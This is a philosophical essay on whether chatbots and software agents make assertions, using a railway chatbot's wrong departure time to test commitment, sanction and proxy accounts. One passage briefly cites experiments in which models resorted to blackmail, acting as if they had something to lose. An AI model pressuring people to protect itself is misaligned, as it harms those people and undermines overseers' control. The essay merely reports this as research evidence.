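Bᵢφ means that the sender, *i*, believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that the receiver, *j*, believes either φ or its negation, and Uifⱼφ means that *j* leans one way without being sure. So the sender must believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The sender doesn't have to find out what the receiver thinks. The sender aims to get the receiver to believe φ, but the receiver is free to distrust the sender.

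This is close to the intention view of assertion, without Grice's requirement that the hearer recognise the speaker's intention, and it shares some of that view's problems. People often restate an agreed price, but two programs that have just agreed on five dollars can't use "inform" to do so, because each believes that the other already knows the price. An agent can use "disconfirm" to tell a receiver that something it believes is false, and "cancel" to withdraw a request. But the FIPA standard has no dedicated acts for demanding reasons or withdrawing a claim, as the challenge and the retraction in the railway example would require.

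The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998, while FIPA was still drafting the standard, that nobody outside a program could check whether it complied. Suppose a program sends the message that it is raining. To find out whether it believes this, an inspector could look for "raining" in a list called "beliefs", but most programs have no such list, and two programs with identical lists may behave quite differently. If any description of a program's beliefs will do, a designer can make the program compliant just by writing in a comment that it complies. The standard therefore can't be used to settle which program is at fault in a dispute between two of them.

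Singh also asked whether a program that sends "inform" without the required belief has informed anyone. The definition leaves this unclear. If the precondition works like Searle's rule for checkmate, the program has not performed the act, and if it works like Williamson's norm, the program has performed it, but improperly. Researchers can now recover belief-like states from some models, which weakens Singh's objection slightly, but a company rarely lets its trading partners inspect its agents that closely.

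### Debtors and creditors

Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, proposed to define messages instead by the commitments that agents take on by sending them. Someone who makes the winning bid at an auction owes the money even if they didn't mean to bid. On this approach, a message likewise creates a public commitment, which a *debtor* owes to a *creditor*. Anyone with access to the messages can work out who owes what to whom without knowing what the agents were thinking.

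The logic in Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, distinguishes two kinds of commitment. A *practical* commitment is an obligation to bring something about, and a *dialectical* one takes a position on a fact. A stock quote may be a dialectical commitment that the price is five dollars, a practical commitment to sell at five dollars, or both. The railway chatbot's commitment would be dialectical, and might look like this:

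C(chatbot, passenger, today is a weekday, the last train leaves at 23:10)

The chatbot is the debtor and the passenger is the creditor. The third entry is a condition, and the fourth is what the debtor is committed to if the condition holds. A practical commitment with the same fourth entry would oblige the debtor to make sure the train runs.

Dialectical commitments are a good record of positions, but a dialectical commitment is not in itself a claim. Singh says an agent may take such a position purely for the sake of argument, as does the person in Marsili's example who defends eating children.

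The logic also has a rule that a commitment ends when its content becomes true. This makes sense for a promise to deliver goods, since the seller no longer owes them once they arrive. For claims, the rule means that a commitment to something already true is never active, so a clerk who correctly says that the office is open owes the passenger nothing. A false claim can stay on the record. The rule fits Marsili's accountability, which matters only if the content is false. It does not fit discursive responsibility, because a passenger may ask the clerk for reasons whether or not the clerk is right.

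Singh also considers a rule against contradictory commitments, which applies separately to each pair of debtor and creditor. The chatbot therefore breaks no rule of the logic if it tells one passenger 23:10 and another 22:40. Anyone who runs a market or a railway would want an extra rule to cover this. Singh's 1998 proposal included one that required sellers to quote the same price to different buyers within a set period.

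Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) extended the idea with what they called artificial institutions. Each consists of concepts, authorisations to perform certain actions, conventions for performing them, and norms. Fornara and colleagues kept a message format compatible with FIPA's, but defined the communicative acts by their effects on commitments.

Such systems rely on rules of Searle's "counts as" form. The logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot had formalised these in 1996, writing A ⇒ₛ B for "A counts as B in institution *s*". Raising a hand, for example, counts as a bid in an auction house but not in a restaurant. Jones and Sergot also distinguished having the power to do something from having permission. A priest whose bishop has forbidden him to marry a couple may still have the power to do so, in which case the wedding is valid even though he lacked permission. An institution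 could likewise rule that sending an "inform" message counts as a commitment to its content, while forbidding agents to send one without evidence. A program that sent one without evidence would still have committed itself, which resolves the uncertainty about insincere messages.

Protocols for language-model agents have mostly not adopted these ideas. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, a message includes the sender's role and parts containing text, files or data, and the protocol tracks whether a task is in progress, complete or failed. The 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, let a tool mark its result as an error. Neither protocol labels a message as a claim or specifies what a sender must believe or later defend. Agents have to infer this from the wording, as people do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from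 2025, is closer to Singh's approach because it uses signed records, but these record what a user has authorised an agent to buy, not what anyone has claimed.

The commitment-based systems show that a community can give messages many of the public effects of claims without examining any sender's mind. Davidson's example of the actor does not undermine them, because the programs have no equivalent of a stage on which to send "inform" without meaning it. But a record that names a program as debtor has no effect until someone acts on it, and in a market for software agents, the companies behind the programs accept the rules and pay for breaches. Rules can therefore make a message binding on someone without making it binding on the program. The passenger, moreover, never joined such a system. She asked a question in English, and only the ordinary practice of holding speakers to their word could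 make the answer binding.

On the commitment view, the chatbot's reply about the 23:10 was a claim only if it made someone responsible for its truth. The chatbot could defend or withdraw the reply during the conversation. By the time the passenger missed her train, the company was probably the one still bound by the reply, if anyone was.

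## Sanctions and what a speaker has to lose

A ticket clerk who keeps giving out wrong times loses the trust of passengers, and perhaps the job. Passengers may stop trusting the railway's chatbot too, but it is much less clear that the chatbot then loses anything. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn think that this difference prevents chatbots from making claims. Their argument in *AI assertion* runs as follows:

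1. An asserter must produce outputs with a descriptive function, the function of being true or informative.
2. An asserter must also be open to sanction by the agents it interacts with, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.
3. The outputs of a base model have no descriptive function.
4. Further training for correctness or groundedness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but it does not make the model open to sanction.
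5. Therefore neither base models nor models with this further training can assert anything.

### How outputs get a function

On Graham's account, a heart's function comes from the history that explains why hearts still exist, and nobody has to intend it. Training can supply a similar history. It repeatedly adjusts a network to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely, so whatever made them score well helps explain why the network now produces more of them.

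A base model's outputs scored well in training when they matched the training text. If that text included a detective story in which the last train to Leeds leaves at 23:10, predicting "23:10" there scored as well as predicting a time from a real timetable. A base model produces many true sentences because people write many, but the training did not select them for being true. Butlin and Viebahn therefore think its outputs may have only the function of being statistically probable.

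If a developer then rewards replies for being correct, truth begins to explain why the model answers as it does. An individual reply can have the function of being true and still be false, just as acorns have the function of producing oaks although most never do. This may be the case with the reply about the 23:10. If only true replies could have this function, nobody could ever make a mistaken claim, and the requirement would be useless.

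Developers don't always reward what they mean to reward. A rater who can't check a departure time may prefer whichever reply sounds more confident, and if enough raters do this, the replies acquire the function of sounding right. Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" is less of a problem. It encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, but only correct guesses score, so training still keeps habits because they produce true answers. Butlin and Viebahn are right to say only that further training *may* supply a descriptive function.

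A talking clock has a descriptive function as well, so their case against treating such devices as speakers depends on the requirement about sanctions.

### The thermometer with a button

According to Butlin and Viebahn, people can sanction a speaker for what it asserts only if three conditions hold:

- Tracking: the people it talks to keep track of its credibility.
- Sensitivity: the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
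- Loss: losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn apply these conditions to LaMDA and Sparrow, two early chatbots from Google and DeepMind. People can keep track of how accurate and consistent a chatbot is. They think some chatbots may also meet the sensitivity condition, because human ratings shape their behaviour during training. But in a passage that Löhr quotes, Butlin and Viebahn say such systems have no interests of their own, so nothing can be good or bad for them. LaMDA and Sparrow therefore fail the loss condition.

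This somewhat overstates how sensitive a chatbot is to its hearers' opinions. The raters who shape a model are rarely the people it later talks to, and a passenger's loss of trust in the chatbot doesn't change it unless somebody passes her complaint to the developer. Löhr imagines a household assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning from its owner after purchase. If the owner complains that a film didn't start at eight, the complaint can change the program that made the mistake. Such an assistant would be sensitive to its hearer's opinion, as a clerk is.

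Butlin and Viebahn defend the loss condition with the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button, which people can press when a reading is inaccurate. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People are tracking its credibility, and it responds to their feedback. Yet it seems implausible that the thermometer asserts anything, or that pressing the button sanctions it. They conclude that tracking and sensitivity are not enough, and that the thermometer falls short because it has nothing to lose.

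But Williams and Bayne point out that the thermometer also can't defend or explain its readings, doesn't switch between stating, asking and pretending, and has no abstract states resembling beliefs. If we imagine adding these features, they say, it becomes less obvious that the thermometer isn't making something like an assertion.

Now suppose instead that each press of the button hurts the thermometer, and that it recalibrates itself to stop the pain. It would then deserve sympathy, but its display of "19°C" would look no more like a claim than before. Butlin and Viebahn can accept this, because they say that having something to lose is necessary for assertion, not that it is sufficient. But if the thermometer fails to assert with or without the pain, the original example is weak evidence that it fails because it has nothing to lose.

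### Speakers beyond the reach of sanctions

Some people who make claims seem unlikely to be hurt by a loss of credibility. If an unsigned post falsely alleges that the railway skips brake inspections, for example, readers don't know whom to distrust in future. Goldberg's *Anonymous Assertions* (2013) treats such claims as assertions, but argues that anonymity reduces what speakers and hearers may expect of each other, partly because there are few ways to enforce a speaker's responsibilities. On this view, a claim gives less assurance when enforcement is weak, but it is still an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn can agree, because they require only that others be *able* to sanction the speaker, and readers could do so if they learned who wrote the post.

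A dying witness is a harder case for Butlin and Viebahn. After a collision, a fatally injured train driver tells a paramedic that the signal was green, and dies a minute later. The driver has surely made a claim, and courts in the common-law tradition long accepted such statements as evidence. Everybody knows who made the claim, but if investigators later find that the signal was red, their distrust can't hurt the driver, unless a damaged reputation can harm someone after death, which philosophers dispute. To include the driver, Butlin and Viebahn would have to say that losing credibility would have been bad for the driver in other circumstances.

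A man who doesn't care whether anyone believes him can still make an assertion, such as telling a stranger that the last train has gone. Losing credibility may still be bad for him, since he may one day need people to believe that his house is on fire. So the loss condition must concern a speaker's interests, not only their feelings about reputation. Williams and Bayne doubt that losing credibility is bad for toddlers in any robust sense, and use this to argue that sanctionability is a matter of degree. But toddlers have interests too, and will need people to believe them later.

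With these adjustments, the loss condition requires only that a speaker have interests that a loss of credibility could damage in some circumstances. That covers all these people and still excludes the thermometer. But it no longer requires that a speaker risk anything by making a particular claim, so it is less clear why having interests should matter.

### Whether the practice needs every speaker to have a stake

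One reason might be that sanctions keep speakers honest enough for others to listen to them. Graham says the loss of credibility plays a part in this. But a practice can depend on most people having something to lose without requiring it of everyone. Poker would be a different game if no player minded losing, but a billionaire who plays for pennies still makes bets, even though losing them does him no harm.

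Bruner (2024), in *Assertions*, uses a mathematical model to examine how well the threat of lost credibility works. Alf wants Betty to invest in his bakery, and she wants to invest only if he believes that the market is favourable. He always knows whether it is. If it isn't, he can refrain from claiming that it is, or he can lie. Betty can take his word or check it. Checking costs her *m*. If she catches him lying, she pays a further cost, *c*, to punish him, and he loses credibility worth *s*. In an unfavourable market, their payoffs are:

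| | Betty takes his word | Betty checks |
|---|---|---|
| Alf is honest | Alf 0, Betty 1 | Alf 0, Betty 1 − m |
| Alf lies | Alf 1, Betty 0 | Alf −s, Betty 1 − m − c |

If Alf is always honest, Betty does better not to check. If she never checks, he does better to lie, and then she does better to check, as long as checking and punishing don't reduce her payoff too much. In the only stable outcome, he sometimes lies and she sometimes checks. If the market is favourable with probability *q*, Alf lies in an unfavourable market with probability m/[(1 − q)(1 − c)]. Betty checks with probability 1/(1 + s).

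Suppose q = 0.5, m = 0.2 and c = 0.4. Alf then lies in 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6), or two thirds, of unfavourable markets, so when he says the market is favourable, the probability that he believes it rises only from 50% to 60%. Bruner expects a similar result when speakers believe what they say but lack good evidence for it.

In the model, as long as Alf has something to lose, the amount (*s*) doesn't affect how often he lies. A larger *s* only lets Betty check less often. She checks half the time if *s* = 1 and a quarter of the time if *s* = 3. Real cases are less simple, since Betty may not know how much Alf values his reputation. Still, the model gives a reason not to assume that a speaker with more at stake is more honest.

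Guilt works better in Bruner's model. If Alf's guilt about lying would outweigh his pleasure from the investment, he never lies, and if Betty knows this, she has no reason to check. She benefits because something in Alf reliably prevents him from lying. In people, guilt does this by being unpleasant. Training might give a machine an equally reliable disposition that causes it no discomfort, and hearers would benefit just as much.

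So the need to keep claims honest doesn't justify requiring every speaker to have something to lose. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that they are asking what makes an individual a participant in the practice, not what keeps the practice going. But then their case for that requirement rests mainly on the thermometer example, and the requirement is the premise of their argument most open to doubt.

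### What could give a machine interests

If the condition is right, a machine needs interests before it can make claims. Butlin and Viebahn offer no theory of interests but, as Williams and Bayne report, they suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings, to have interests. They see little reason to think that the chatbots of the time met either requirement. The journal accepted their article in April 2024, when few chatbots remembered past conversations or worked on long tasks on their own.

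When developers speak of rewarding a model in training, the reward is a number that determines how the network's settings change, and the calculation would work the same way if the model felt nothing. Rewards can give a model's outputs a function without giving the model interests, just as a knife has a function but isn't harmed by being blunt. Training by reward might conceivably produce a system with interests, since natural selection doesn't require feelings either and it produced animals that suffer. But the use of rewards isn't evidence that training has done so. The rewards have also usually stopped by the time a passenger asks the model about a train.

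Lasting memory addresses a different problem. If a chatbot retains nothing from one conversation to the next, it is hard to say who would suffer from a passenger's later distrust. A chatbot that remembered which passengers had stopped believing it, and took more care with them, would come much closer to meeting the tracking and sensitivity conditions. But a spam filter can remember every message its users rescue from the junk folder, and adjust to them, without minding its mistakes.

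Goals are a more promising source of interests. Suppose the company has an agent negotiate with hotels for several weeks to get rooms for stranded passengers. If the agent exaggerates the number of passengers and the hotels stop believing it, it will get fewer rooms. Losing credibility is bad for the agent's goal, but whether it is bad for the agent depends on what it takes to care about a goal. If steering towards a goal is enough, a thermostat cares about the temperature of a room, and the thermometer with a button cares about its own accuracy. The thermometer would then have something to lose, and the example would no longer show what Butlin and Viebahn want it to show. They need a kind of caring that requires more than steering towards a goal but doesn't require consciousness, since they offer caring as an alternative to consciousness.

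The railway company is an awkward case because it makes claims in its own name and is harmed when passengers stop believing them, yet few people think that a company is conscious. If harm to the company is really harm to its staff and shareholders, then the chatbot could also have an interest in being believed through them, since they suffer when passengers distrust it. If instead the company has interests of its own because it pursues profit through every change of staff and strategy, then an agent that pursued a goal as persistently might have them too.

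A chatbot's statements that it has feelings are poor evidence that it has interests, because it was trained on text in which many people care what others think of them. In 2022 the Google employee Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was conscious, and the company replied that the evidence did not support his claim. The Conversation's *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?* argued that a machine would have moral status only if it had an inner life that gave it a genuine interest in not being harmed, and that LaMDA almost certainly had no such inner life.

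Behaviour that requires the system to give something up would be better evidence. Researchers could give an agent a public record of its accuracy and see whether it sacrificed progress on its assigned task to protect that record. This would be stronger evidence if nobody had told the agent to value the record, it made the same choice in settings unlike those in its training, and researchers could find an internal state that drove the choice. The models in Anthropic's blackmail experiments behaved as if they had something to lose, but they may have been imitating stories. Even a clear result would show only that an agent cared in the sense of giving something lasting weight in its choices. It would not show that the agent was conscious, so people who think caring requires consciousness would remain unconvinced.

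### Closing the tab

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also argues that language models make no assertions because nothing can hurt them, but is concerned with how hearers treat speakers. The argument has these steps:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to a conversational partner's goals and to act accordingly.
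2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To make an assertion, a speaker must be able to transmit knowledge in the way that the most successful assertions do.
5. Being able to transmit knowledge in that way requires being able to speak cooperatively.
6. Therefore present language models cannot make assertions.

Respect here means taking something into account when deciding what to do, rather than admiring it. Almotahari takes this sense from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who observed that a boxer may respect an opponent's left hook. A clerk with discursive respect takes into account that the passenger wants to get home, and tries to give her the right time for that reason.

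Almotahari doesn't deny that people can learn things from a chatbot, just as they can learn the time from a reliable clock. But a passenger who trusts a clerk's word relies on the clerk to try to get things right for her. If she found out the clerk didn't care whether she got home, she would need another reason to believe the answer, such as a good record of accuracy.

Almotahari argues from fairness that models are incapable of discursive respect. When people cooperate, someone who receives respect and gives none is taking advantage of the other. For instance, a man at a station wrongs a lost stranger in a small way if he asks whether she needs help, then says he was only curious and walks off when she begins to explain. So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, users would owe them respect in return. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes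 it no apology. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no discursive respect for the user.

Some users feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who feel uncomfortable about hurting a dog in a video game, although they know it isn't real. Almotahari suggests that people owe each other respect partly because disrespect can make a person feel small, and a language model can't suffer in this way.

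The premise most open to doubt is that anyone who shows respect in a cooperative exchange is therefore owed it. Almotahari already allows for exceptions in the other direction, such as adults who respect very young children's goals when talking to them but don't expect the same in return, because they are acting as caretakers. There may also be speakers who show respect and are owed none. A radio presenter may take great care to get the travel news right, but a listener who switches off mid-sentence doesn't wrong the presenter. Almotahari could reply that a broadcast isn't a joint activity. But the more natural explanation is that switching off doesn't hurt the presenter, and the same explanation fits the closed tab. A chatbot might be disposed to give proper weight to the passenger's goals and still be owed nothing, because nothing she does can hurt it.

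Almotahari uses this argument to raise a further doubt, that language models may not understand what it is for an English sentence to be true. Extending Dummett's comparison between truth and winning at chess, Almotahari argues that understanding truth requires knowing how to use it to get things right for a hearer. An injured violinist still knows how to play, because only the injury stands in the way. But a language model, according to Almotahari, lacks something its makers would have to add, a vulnerability that would give people a duty to respect it. It is hard to see how this vulnerability would help a model understand what truth is.

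### Vulnerability as the missing ingredient

Butlin and Viebahn think a speaker must be vulnerable to a penalty for its own mistakes, whereas Almotahari thinks it must be vulnerable to being slighted by its hearer. On both views, people might learn as much from an invulnerable machine as from a clerk. Both views also imply that if two machines gave the same answers, for the same reasons and with the same care, but only one had something to lose, only that one could make claims.

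Cappelen and Dever would probably say that both arguments mistake a feature of human speakers for a feature of assertion. Williams and Bayne reply that a less human-centred theory would have to prove better than the existing ones. That is fair, but the arguments about thermometers and closed tabs still do not show that vulnerability is essential to assertion.

By Butlin and Viebahn's standard, the chatbot did not assert that the last train leaves at 23:10, because the passenger's loss of trust was bad for the company but not for the chatbot. If the reply put anyone's credibility at stake, it was the company's, just as a poker program bets with its owner's money.

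## Machines that speak for someone else

In March 2017 Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones. Obama replied through a spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, who said that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. Although Lewis spoke the words, the denial was Obama's. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* uses this example to introduce claims that one party makes through another's words. If a chatbot can do what Lewis did, the railway company may have claimed through the chatbot that the last train leaves at 23:10, even if the chatbot had no intentions and nothing to lose.

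### What a spokesperson does

Ludwig calls the party who speaks the proxy, and the party they speak for the principal. A proxy assertion requires the following:

- The principal has authorised the proxy to speak on the principal's behalf.
- The audience understands the general practice of speaking through others.
- The audience knows that the principal has authorised this particular proxy.

The proxy's words then commit the principal as if the principal had said them. The principal may be asleep or even dead at the time, because the principal's part was to appoint the proxy and give instructions.

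A proxy makes a claim on her principal's behalf, not her own. Richard Nixon's spokesman once denied that a decision about a man named Fitzgerald had ever reached the president. The spokesman may have thought the denial was false. On Ludwig's account, if it was false and Nixon knew it, Nixon was the one who lied. A spokesperson need only believe that she is saying what her principal wants to claim.

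### A child sent for flour

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, applied this idea to machines at a time when the typical talking program gave driving directions. He compared such programs to a child on an errand. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy wholewheat flour. He doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to speak well enough to buy the flour, but if anyone asks why the family wanted wholewheat, Bart has to answer.

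On Nickel's account, then, the machine composes the content, and a person or company supplies the force and takes ultimate responsibility. A human speaker normally does all of this alone. A thermometer composes nothing, since its designer can say in advance what it will show at any temperature. But a program that gives directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk may produce a route that no one has considered. Nickel thinks such programs can even be insincere in a sense. For example, a coffee chain might pay engineers to make a navigation system misreport the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops.

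Nickel also allows that responsibility may lie "with nobody at all". Suppose an airline's ticketing program sells tickets at the old price after a recent price rise, and the airline says the sales don't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions. He thinks laws and institutions partly determine whom, if anyone, a program speaks for.

### Fines from a police robot

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, explain how a principal's standing commitments can become speech acts. Suppose a state taxes all income at 6%. It is then committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, but it hasn't yet made that demand. A tax official makes it by sending a letter on the state's behalf. The official needs only to have the state's authority and keep within its commitments, and doesn't need the intention Grice described, that the taxpayer recognise what the official is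 trying to do.

Their main example is RobotCop, an imaginary police robot that patrols a German motorway. It measures speeds, asks drivers why they were speeding, and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some machines, acting as proxies, convey information in words, and what they convey is within their principal's commitments.
2. A machine that does this performs speech acts if it has the objective of communicating, even without Grice's further objective that the audience recognise this.
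3. Therefore some machines can perform speech acts.

Green and Michel doubt that a simpler system that only photographs speeding cars and mails fines asserts anything, because an objective, in their sense, requires mental representations.

Arora's 2024 account is less demanding, since it applies even to talking clocks. It attributes a machine's claims to the people who designed or deployed it. In the railway case, the company that deployed the chatbot is a better candidate than the designer, because it chose to have a chatbot answer passengers under its name.

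### Two chatbots and one train

The railway company seems to meet Ludwig's conditions. It put the chatbot on its website to answer passengers' questions, and passengers know that companies speak through representatives.

But the chatbot's answer of 23:10 was wrong, which is a problem for Green and Michel. The company's timetable commits it to 22:40, so if a proxy has to stay within its principal's commitments, the chatbot would have spoken for the company only if it had said 22:40. Similarly, a letter demanding $3,500 from a taxpayer who owes $3,000 would exceed the state's commitments. An account of assertion must allow a company to speak through a machine even when the machine is wrong. Green and Michel want this too, since they say that an official who manipulates the figures lies on the state's behalf.

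Ludwig's account has a similar difficulty. He thinks that when a spokesperson chooses her own words, the principal claims only the gist, which is what the principal intended to convey and whatever straightforwardly follows from it. The principal may disavow the rest, along with anything contrary to instructions. In April 2017, for example, the White House press secretary Sean Spicer said that even Hitler hadn't used chemical weapons, and people did not take the administration to be committed to this. If the railway company instructed its chatbot to give only times from the timetable, the company could apparently disavow the 23:10 as well.

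The distinction between power and permission, which Jones and Sergot used to explain how a forbidden wedding can be valid, solves both problems. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, argues that principals authorise proxies by transferring a power to them, and that a proxy's act counts as the principal's only if it falls within that power. The company can give its chatbot the power to state train times in its name, but permit it to state only correct ones. A ticket clerk who misreads the timetable has disobeyed an instruction to read it carefully, but is still speaking for the company. Ludwig allows for something like this too, comparing it to a general power of attorney, under which a proxy can commit a principal to things the principal never intended. On this reading, the company did claim that the last train leaves at 23:10. If the chatbot had given an opinion about football,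 the company would have claimed nothing, because the chatbot had no power to speak for it on that subject.

Suppose the passenger had asked a general-purpose chatbot on her phone and got the same answer. Its developer has no position on the Leeds timetable and hasn't undertaken to answer questions about it. A developer can make a program that answers questions without authorising it to answer them in the developer's name. Williams and Bayne point out that in typical conversations with such chatbots, nobody is clearly the principal.

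The passenger herself could turn the answer into a claim by sending it to her friend as her own. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) accepts that a machine's output can become a proxy assertion when a person authorises or adopts it, but adds that accepting responsibility for a claim doesn't supply grounds for it. If the passenger tells her friend 23:10, she is responsible for that claim, but she has no more evidence for it than before.

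### Endorsing every answer in advance

According to Williams and Bayne, the police department in Green and Michel's example gives its robot's outputs "blanket endorsement". A railway company could do the same by announcing that it stands behind all of its chatbot's outputs about trains. But it is not obvious that the company would then be asserting each later output.

Green and Michel themselves supply a reason for doubt. In October 2020 someone asserts that if Joe Biden wins the election, he will tackle the pandemic. Once Biden has won, the speaker is committed to the claim that he will tackle it, but hasn't asserted this. The company likewise announces a conditional, that if the chatbot says a train leaves at a certain time, it does. When the chatbot says 23:10, the announcement commits the company to that time but doesn't amount to asserting it. Similarly, a man who tells a friend that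 a printed timetable is correct commits himself to hundreds of departure times without telling the friend when any particular train leaves.

However, that man is vouching for sentences that would exist anyway. The railway company also arranged for the chatbot to address passengers on its behalf. This is more like giving someone a signed blank cheque. If the holder fills in £80, the signer has agreed to pay £80 without choosing the amount. So endorsing every answer in advance is not enough to assert each one, but authorising a proxy to give the answers may be, provided the audience understands the arrangement.

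Ludwig shows how a group such as a company can claim something that none of its members believes, even without a machine. In his example, the members of a chess club vote on whether the library is central, whether Friday night is convenient and whether the facilities are adequate. Each proposal wins two thirds of the vote, but a different third votes against each one. The club can sincerely announce that the library meets all three conditions, although no member thinks so. For Ludwig, such a group is sincere if its members are jointly committed to acting on what it says.

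The railway's staff went on running the last train at 22:40, so nobody there was committed to acting on the company's claim that it left at 23:10. By Ludwig's test, the claim was therefore insincere, which is odd because no one meant to deceive the passenger. The test works for announcements that a group has discussed, but it needs some allowance for mistakes that a proxy makes without the group's knowledge.

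### Relaying words and choosing them

Williams and Bayne also report, as a dilemma, Butlin and Viebahn's argument about proxies in *AI assertion*. A proxy who only relays words, for example by reading out a script, conveys someone else's claim and makes none of her own. A proxy with discretion makes her own claims about what her principal believes. To make them, she needs every ability that assertion normally requires, and others must be able to sanction her if she misreports her principal. So if a chatbot only relays words, it asserts nothing, and if it has discretion, calling it a proxy doesn't answer any of the doubts about whether it can assert.

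A defender of the proxy view can accept that a chatbot which relays words asserts nothing, because the company may still have made a claim through it. Williams and Bayne object that advanced chatbots seem to be much more than conduits. They are, but someone can do most of the work on a message without making the claim. A ghostwriter may choose every argument and every word of a politician's speech, yet the claims in it are the politician's. (The politician normally reads the speech before giving it, whereas nobody at the company read the sentence about the 23:10. That is why the company's claim has to rest on the power it gave the chatbot and not on approval of the sentence.)

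Butlin and Viebahn seem to be wrong that a proxy with discretion makes claims about its principal's beliefs. If a clerk's statement that the last train leaves at 23:10 were about the company's beliefs, it would be true whenever the company believed the train left then, even if it left earlier. But a passenger who missed the train for that reason would rightly say the statement was false, because it was about the train. Ludwig's account explains this better, since it holds that a spokesperson presents her principal as making a claim about the world.

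This reduces what a proxy needs but doesn't eliminate it. Ludwig's spokesperson still has beliefs about what her principal wants to say, and Garcia-Godinez insists that a proxy must be an autonomous agent, not an instrument. Green and Michel try to meet the remaining requirement by appealing to objectives, which a machine might have without being conscious. A proxy probably doesn't need anything of its own at stake, because its words risk the principal's credibility. For example, Lisa can buy flour for her father even if the shopkeeper's opinion of her makes no difference to her.

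If the railway's chatbot isn't an agent, it isn't a proxy in Garcia-Godinez's sense. The company could still use it as an instrument for making claims, as it might use a signed form letter. The argument about agency therefore matters more to whether the chatbot itself performs speech acts than to whether the company does.

### A right to hold someone to it

Löhr argues that the company is often the wrong party to treat as the speaker. In his view, an assertion creates an obligation to a particular person. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you have an obligation to that friend, and normally to nobody else, to be right and to have a good reason for what you say. A drunk driver, by contrast, must answer to the whole community as well as to the victims.

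Löhr thinks the proxy view works for shopping. If a customer orders chocolate through Alexa 2.0, a household assistant Löhr imagines, and receives socks, Amazon owes the customer an apology. But if Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible. Amazon sold a learning device, and the manual warned that it would make mistakes while it learned. Amazon's engineers don't control what it says, and a technician who inspected it would find nothing wrong. If such mistakes went on for too long, Amazon would be liable for a defective product, but it still wouldn't have to stand by what Alexa said about the weather. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap, because the user has a right to hold someone to the statement but there is no one to hold responsible.

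His argument relies too heavily on control and foresight. A speaker who lacks them can be excused from blame and still be committed to what was said. Suppose a railway company chose and trained a clerk carefully, and could not have foreseen that he would misread the timetable one evening. Passengers can still hold the company to what he told them. Amazon's position is different because, in Löhr's story, it never undertook to answer for Alexa's remarks about the weather. If it had advertised them as Amazon's official forecast, it would make sense to complain to Amazon.

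So the gap appears where nobody has accepted the role of principal. This is a serious problem for general-purpose chatbots but a much smaller one for the railway's chatbot, which answers in the company's name and doesn't learn from each passenger as Alexa 2.0 learns from its owner. We can't close the gap by assigning that role to the nearest person. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) hold that a machine's outputs can justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them, and warn against making people answer for claims they never asserted.

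### Denying speech or widening responsibility

Löhr would rather widen our notion of responsibility to cover such chatbots than deny that they speak, because he thinks denial would leave us with no language for describing what they do.

Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue in *Authorship and ChatGPT* that ChatGPT can't promise or assert anything, or take responsibility for its texts. Denying that machines assert still leaves us with more ways to describe their output than Löhr suggests. Green and Michel use the term "verbal signalling" for what a machine does when it produces a sentence and is designed to convey the information in such sentences. A signal can be accurate or misleading without anyone having made a claim. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, keeps even the ordinary words by treating them as part of a make-believe. A drawback of denial is that it implies many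 people who rely on chatbots are mistaken in thinking that anyone has given them an assurance. But people can make the same mistake about an unsigned note, and their mistake doesn't show that there must have been a speaker.

Widening the notion of responsibility is more attractive for a machine like Alexa 2.0, which can correct itself to the person it misled and become less likely to mislead that person again. Hearers can demand both from a speaker, but they can also demand more. The passenger who missed her train wants more than a correction, and a chatbot can't pay for her hotel. Companies could also use a chatbot's responsibility to escape their own, as Air Canada tried to do before a Canadian tribunal in 2024. Löhr could reply that responsibility can be shared, and he compares a company's relation to its chatbot with a parent's relation to a child. Sharing would protect the passenger,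 but only because the company remained responsible. If nobody else is responsible for what a general-purpose chatbot says, widening the notion would give users the right to a correction and little else, so denial is the more honest option until such a chatbot can offer them more.

On the proxy view, the railway company claimed that the last train leaves at 23:10, because it had authorized the chatbot to state train times on its behalf. The chatbot itself need not have claimed anything. If a general-purpose chatbot had given the passenger the same sentence, probably nobody would have claimed it.

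## What audiences, courts and developers treat as a claim

A passenger who asks a chatbot about trains and is told of one at 23:10 would take the answer as a claim, whether the chatbot was the railway's or a general-purpose one on her phone. Some philosophers think that an audience's response is part of what makes an utterance a claim. If so, people who treat chatbots as speakers may be helping to make them speakers. Courts have to decide whose statement a false output was, and developers write honesty rules for their models.

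### Recognising an act

Austin held that a speaker hasn't warned an audience unless there is uptake, meaning that the audience recognises which act the speaker is performing. On a modest reading, uptake completes an act that the speaker began. On a more ambitious reading, the audience's response determines what the act was, as an umpire's call determines whether a batter is out. Only the ambitious reading would let people turn a machine's output into a claim by treating it as one.

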